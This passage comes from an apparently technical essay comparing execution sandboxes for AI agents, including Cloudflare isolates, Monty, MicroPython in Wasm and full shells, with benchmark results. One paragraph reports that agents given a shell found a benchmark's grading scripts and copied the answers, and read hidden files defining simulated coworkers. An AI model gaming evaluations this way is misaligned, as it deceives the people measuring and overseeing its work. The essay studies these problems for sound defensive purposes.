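  modules: { "agent.js": agentCode },
  env: { SALES: sales, RATES: rates, REPO: repo },
  globalOutbound: null,      // fetch() now throws an error
});
```

The new program doesn't need pandas, because the task is one multiplication per row. It doesn't start Git either, although the host may well run ordinary Git inside `commit()`. Somebody still has to write the three objects, but the model writes the rest.

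Isolates start so quickly that the host can create one for each program and then discard it. Code Mode also saves tokens, the units of text that companies use to measure and bill a model's work. Varda and colleagues say that converting an MCP server to TypeScript can cut token use by 81%. The software company WorkOS attributes that figure, in its account of a Cloudflare presentation, to one complex task with 31 events, so it's a poor guide to the average saving.

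The saving can be much larger for a service with many functions. In *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, Carey calculates that describing all of the roughly 2,500 operations in Cloudflare's interface as separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens. Carey's server needs about 1,000 because it offers only two tools, one to search the descriptions and one to run code. However, the code receives a single object that can send any request the user's permissions allow. If the user approved everything when connecting, the code has broad authority even though it runs in a capability sandbox.

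OpenAI offers something similar. According to *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model's JavaScript runs in a fresh V8 runtime with no packages, direct network access or way to start other programs.

### The JavaScript catch

Varda and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the agent to write JavaScript is a drawback, but they don't consider it much of a burden, since models can write any major language. Dynamic Workers can also run Python and Wasm, but small JavaScript programs load and run much faster.

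That is less true of libraries than of the language itself. A model can switch immediately from Python to JavaScript, but it can't use pandas there. Cloudflare has since added a tool that fetches npm packages and bundles them with the model's code, and a virtual file system that programs use through typed methods. One customer, Zite, runs millions of requests a day for model-written applications on Dynamic Workers, and its new code still depends on existing libraries. Its technology chief praised the service's speed and its compatibility with Node.js, which let Zite support hundreds of outside integrations.

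Cloudflare, which also sells containers, concedes in *Welcome to Agents Week* (2026) that "coding agents genuinely need containers" because they use a file system, Git, a shell and arbitrary programs. It complains that developers also start a full container for agents that only make a few calls to online services.

### Monty, MicroPython and error messages

Monty, the interpreter that Pydantic chose over Pyodide, applies the same idea to Python. The model's code can reach files, settings and the network only through functions the developer supplies. In an example from Pydantic's *Monty*, the code calls `nutrition('chocolate bar')`, which runs on the host and returns only the number of calories to the sandbox.

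Pydantic measured 0.8 milliseconds to get a new Monty sandbox and add two numbers in it, compared with 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container and 2,700 for Pyodide inside Deno. The comparison favors Monty because its sandbox comes from a pool that the application has already started, while the others start from scratch.

Monty is gaining features quickly. In February 2026 it didn't support classes (Willison, 2026, *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*). By August it had simple classes and 13 standard modules, and by November 32 modules and `match` statements, according to Pydantic's *Limitations*. Pydantic deliberately left out `socket`, `subprocess` and `threading` because they would breach the sandbox, while some other missing modules haven't been built yet. According to the podcast Talk Python, Monty will never support third-party packages or the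 full standard library, so a model that would otherwise use pandas has to use something like the `csv` module.

MicroPython is an older, small version of Python for microcontrollers. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes packaging it as a 362-kilobyte Wasm file that other Python programs can use as a sandbox. The interpreter normally runs one script and stops, which would lose an agent's variables between steps. Willison's version keeps them by running a loop that waits for the host to supply the next piece of code.

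Willison argues that Monty's gaps matter little to a model, because it can read an error saying that classes aren't supported and try another approach. A human with a large old program would get the same error and have weeks of work to do. Monty rejects unsupported syntax with a specific message before any code runs, according to Pydantic's *Python language / parser*. Curiosity's *The language subset*, the documentation for another company's port of Monty, explains that this timing matters because a program that fails halfway may already have changed something.

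Some differences between Monty and standard Python produce no error, so the model gets no message it could use to correct its code. For example, a Python class can define a `__bool__` method so that its objects count as false in an `if` statement, but Monty ignores the method and treats them as true. Developers who ran into Caja's "gotchas" had a similar problem.

*Beyond Static Endpoints* addresses programs that fail partway through. Its system, ToolPro, compiles the model's Rust program to Wasm. If the program fails to compile or run, the service has it repaired using the error message and tries again, up to a limit. Each external call is labelled as a read or a write. When a repaired program repeats a write that has already succeeded, ToolPro returns the saved result instead of performing the write again, so a retry can't place the same order twice.

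On three realistic workflows, ToolPro raised accuracy from 60% to 93% compared with ordinary one-at-a-time calls, and cut the average time from 30 seconds to 18. On a harder workflow across two services, accuracy rose from 20% to 80%. Each of these figures comes from a handful of runs. On one workflow, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash always succeeded, while the smaller qwen3-coder-flash succeeded 80% of the time. In a separate test, compiling the Rust code took about 30% of the total time, a delay that Monty and JavaScript isolates avoid.

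### Who describes the interface?

Larger comparisons also suggest that recent models can write programs for an unfamiliar interface. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 problems that required calling the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven models did at least as well with Python programs as with ordinary tool messages. The other three (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini) scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with programs because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which stopped the programs from running. The programs ran in an ordinary shell, so the test doesn't measure the effect of restrictions.

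In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) ran a similar comparison with 42 simulated business tools and three models that anyone can download. The table shows how many of 119 tasks each model completed. The "hints" are notes on what each function returns, such as a list of orders with certain fields.

| Model | Ordinary tool calls | Programs with hints | Programs without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
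| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Programs with hints also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary calls. Without hints, two of the three models did much worse than with ordinary calls. A program written all at once has to fit the form of the results before any arrive, whereas a model that calls one tool at a time gets each result before it makes the next call.

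Rai wrote the hints by hand, so some of the work moved from the program to the interface. Automatic conversion doesn't always supply such hints. In Varda and Pai's own example of a generated TypeScript description, every function's output has the type `any`, which gives the model no information about the result. The strongest model in Rai's test hardly needed the hints, so less of this work may be needed as models improve.

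### A full shell against a fixed set of tools

None of these experiments gave the agent an ordinary computer, but those in *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) did. They compared a Unix shell with a restricted Python runtime, close to Code Mode, in which programs could act only through a fixed set of functions. The paper used TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Scores include credit for partly finished tasks.

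| Benchmark and model | Score, shell | Score, restricted | Tokens per task, shell | Tokens per task, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 264,000 | 406,000 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 67.1% | 45.1% | 377,000 | 242,000 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 48.5% | 40.1% | 215,000 | 337,000 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 37.8% | 176,000 | 256,000 |

The shell scored higher every time and usually used fewer tokens. The gap was widest in software engineering and narrowest in corporate law, where the choice of interface made little difference.

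The results also weaken the argument about error messages. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of the restricted programs ran successfully, compared with 92.1% of shell commands. The models could read the errors and try again, but they still did much worse with restricted programs. On APEX-Agents the success rates were much closer, 86.2% and 91.1%, so failed programs can't fully explain the difference in scores there.

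Mak and colleagues had to write the 60 functions for TheAgentCompany, and these didn't cover everything the shell could reach. A more complete set would probably have narrowed the gap. But a company that adopts a restricted runtime also has to write such functions, and its developers can't foresee every one an agent will want. Agents with a shell made up for missing functions themselves. When Mak and colleagues encouraged them to save useful scripts, the agents wrote some for reading scanned PDFs and recalculating spreadsheets, including one apparently built on RapidOCR, an existing text-recognition library.

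The shell's wider access also caused problems during development. Some agents found the benchmark's grading scripts in a public repository and copied the answers. Others read the files that defined their simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers questions. Mak and colleagues had to block the repository and encrypt the files. They recommend the shell where a company can isolate it, and restricted programs where the company's rules require a fixed list of actions.

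### What models do with a whole computer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, tested whether access to a computer helps language models with work other than programming. Their system, LLM-in-Sandbox, gives a model a Linux container with internet access, Python and a few scientific libraries. The model can run any command, edit files and install other software. They compared seven models' results in the sandbox with the same models' direct answers, using problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biomedicine, as well as tasks that involved long documents or precise instructions.

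Most scores rose. GPT-5 went from 87.8% to 97.9% in mathematics, and Qwen3-Coder had the largest gain, 15.5 points, in the same subject. Some scores fell, including GPT-5's in biomedicine, which dropped 6.8 points. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, lost 13.5 points in mathematics and took many steps but made little use of the computer.

With access to a computer, models used as little as an eighth as many tokens on long documents, because they could search a file without reading all of it. They used more tokens on most other tasks. Across all the tasks together, the four models that Cheng and colleagues measured used between 49% and 84% as many tokens as they had without the computer.

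The comparison is between a full computer and none, so it doesn't show that a restricted runtime would have done worse. A model could count the characters in its sentences or search a document in Monty if the host supplied the files. Models other than Qwen3-4B installed packages or used the network in only 6.2% of their steps on average. The figure was 18.4% in chemistry, where outside software could be essential. One model installed Java and OPSIN, a library that turns the names of compounds into molecular structures and that the model could hardly have rewritten from memory.

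The containers used about 50 megabytes of memory each when idle and 200 at their peak, and running the models' commands took less than 4% of the total time. The models accounted for most of the rest, so a faster sandbox would have saved these users little time. Start-up time matters more to a company like Cloudflare, which wants to run a separate program for each of millions of requests.

### Do coding agents have to run the project?

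Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *To Run or Not to Run* that coding agents could often fix a bug without running the project, even though such agents seem the clearest case for a full computer. Coding agents work on existing projects with their own compilers, package managers and tests. The researchers gave three agents 200 real bug reports from well-known Python projects. In one version of the test, they told the agents not to run the project's code and left its dependencies uninstalled, but the agents could still search and edit the files.

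The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, fixed 1.25 percentage points fewer of the bugs on average under this restriction, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Code also used 56% to 62% fewer tokens. An open-source agent with a much weaker model fixed 10% of the bugs with or without the restriction.

A restricted runtime with functions for reading, searching and editing files might therefore be enough for many small repairs. The result applies to bugs that usually need one edit, in popular Python projects that the commercial models may have seen in training. An agent that upgrades a compiler or tracks down a crash on one kind of processor has to run programs. Someone also has to test the finished repair. Lin and colleagues used the benchmark's official tests, which run the project in a container, and a company could similarly run its tests on a separate build server.

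### Ports written by models

When agents do need existing software, models may still reduce the work of porting it. Willison's MicroPython sandbox is an encouraging example. OpenAI's Codex built the first version from a research document that another model had prepared, and also wrote the 78 lines of C that let Python code in the sandbox call functions on the host. Codex's job was easier because the research had found an experimental WASI port by a human programmer. Willison also had Claude Code compile Monty to Wasm in two forms, one for ordinary web pages and one for Pyodide, and test both automatically in a browser.

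These successes show that an experienced programmer can do a small port with a few prompts. The programmer chose the projects, though, so they don't show how often such ports fail. Work like Key Logic's six months on KeyNIX or the three months spent recompiling a desktop for CHERI might take much less time today.

Models don't reduce the work of checking code as easily as the work of writing it. Willison isn't a C programmer, so he read the code, had two models explain it and ran many tests. GPT-5.5 then tried to break out of the sandbox and failed. Even after these checks, Willison released the package as an alpha and recommends it only to people willing to take a significant risk.

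An agent's own tests are weak evidence that its code works. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the agents' own checks. Tests written by someone else are more useful, and a port can often use the ones that came with the original program. Curiosity, for example, reports that its port of Monty passes all but one of the original's conformance tests. Human review takes skill too. *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (2025), a study of developers new to CHERI, gave them a separate exercise in judging other people's porting changes, because someone who can write such a change may still fail to spot a bad one.

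Mistakes in a port also matter less than mistakes in taming. Willison's C code runs inside the Wasm sandbox, so a bug there should at worst make the sandboxed program fail. The host functions run outside it, and a bug in one of them could give the program access to the user's files. Someone porting a program can compare the new version's results with the old one's. Someone taming a library has to establish that no sequence of calls gives away extra authority, which the library's existing tests don't cover. Joe-E's reviewers missed the null-byte trick in a wrapper of a few lines. A model could write a thousand such wrappers in an afternoon, but people would still have to review them.

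### Which tasks need existing software?

The table sorts some common agent tasks by the old software they need, assuming that the host can supply the files and service connections.

| Task | Existing software the agent's code needs | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Collect records from several services, compare them and update one | None | Isolate or Monty |
| Add a dollar column to a sales table | None, since the model can write the arithmetic | Isolate or Monty |
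| Fit a statistical model to the sales figures | pandas and other numerical libraries | Pyodide, if it has the packages, or a container |
| Read scanned contracts | Text-recognition software | Container, or isolate with a host function |
| Fix a small bug | None for the edit, but the whole project for the tests | Isolate for the edit, build server for the tests |
| Upgrade a project's dependencies | Package manager, compiler and tests, used repeatedly | Container or microVM |
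| Train a machine-learning model | PyTorch or a similar library, and usually a graphics processor | Container or microVM |

A task can move between rows as the agent works. An agent that starts by adding up invoices may find that half of them are scanned images. If its sandbox has no text recognition, it has to give up or ask for a larger sandbox. A developer who expects this often may provide a full container from the start.

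The developer could also run the old software, like the text-recognition program or the compiler, unchanged in a container and give the isolate an object with one method, such as `readScan(file)` or `runTests()`. The model's program would then hold only that capability. This works well for a tool that the agent uses in a few predictable ways, but badly for a dependency upgrade, where the agent may need dozens of different commands and can't tell in advance which ones. A developer who tried to support them all would soon end up adding `runCommand(text)`, which would give the program a shell again.
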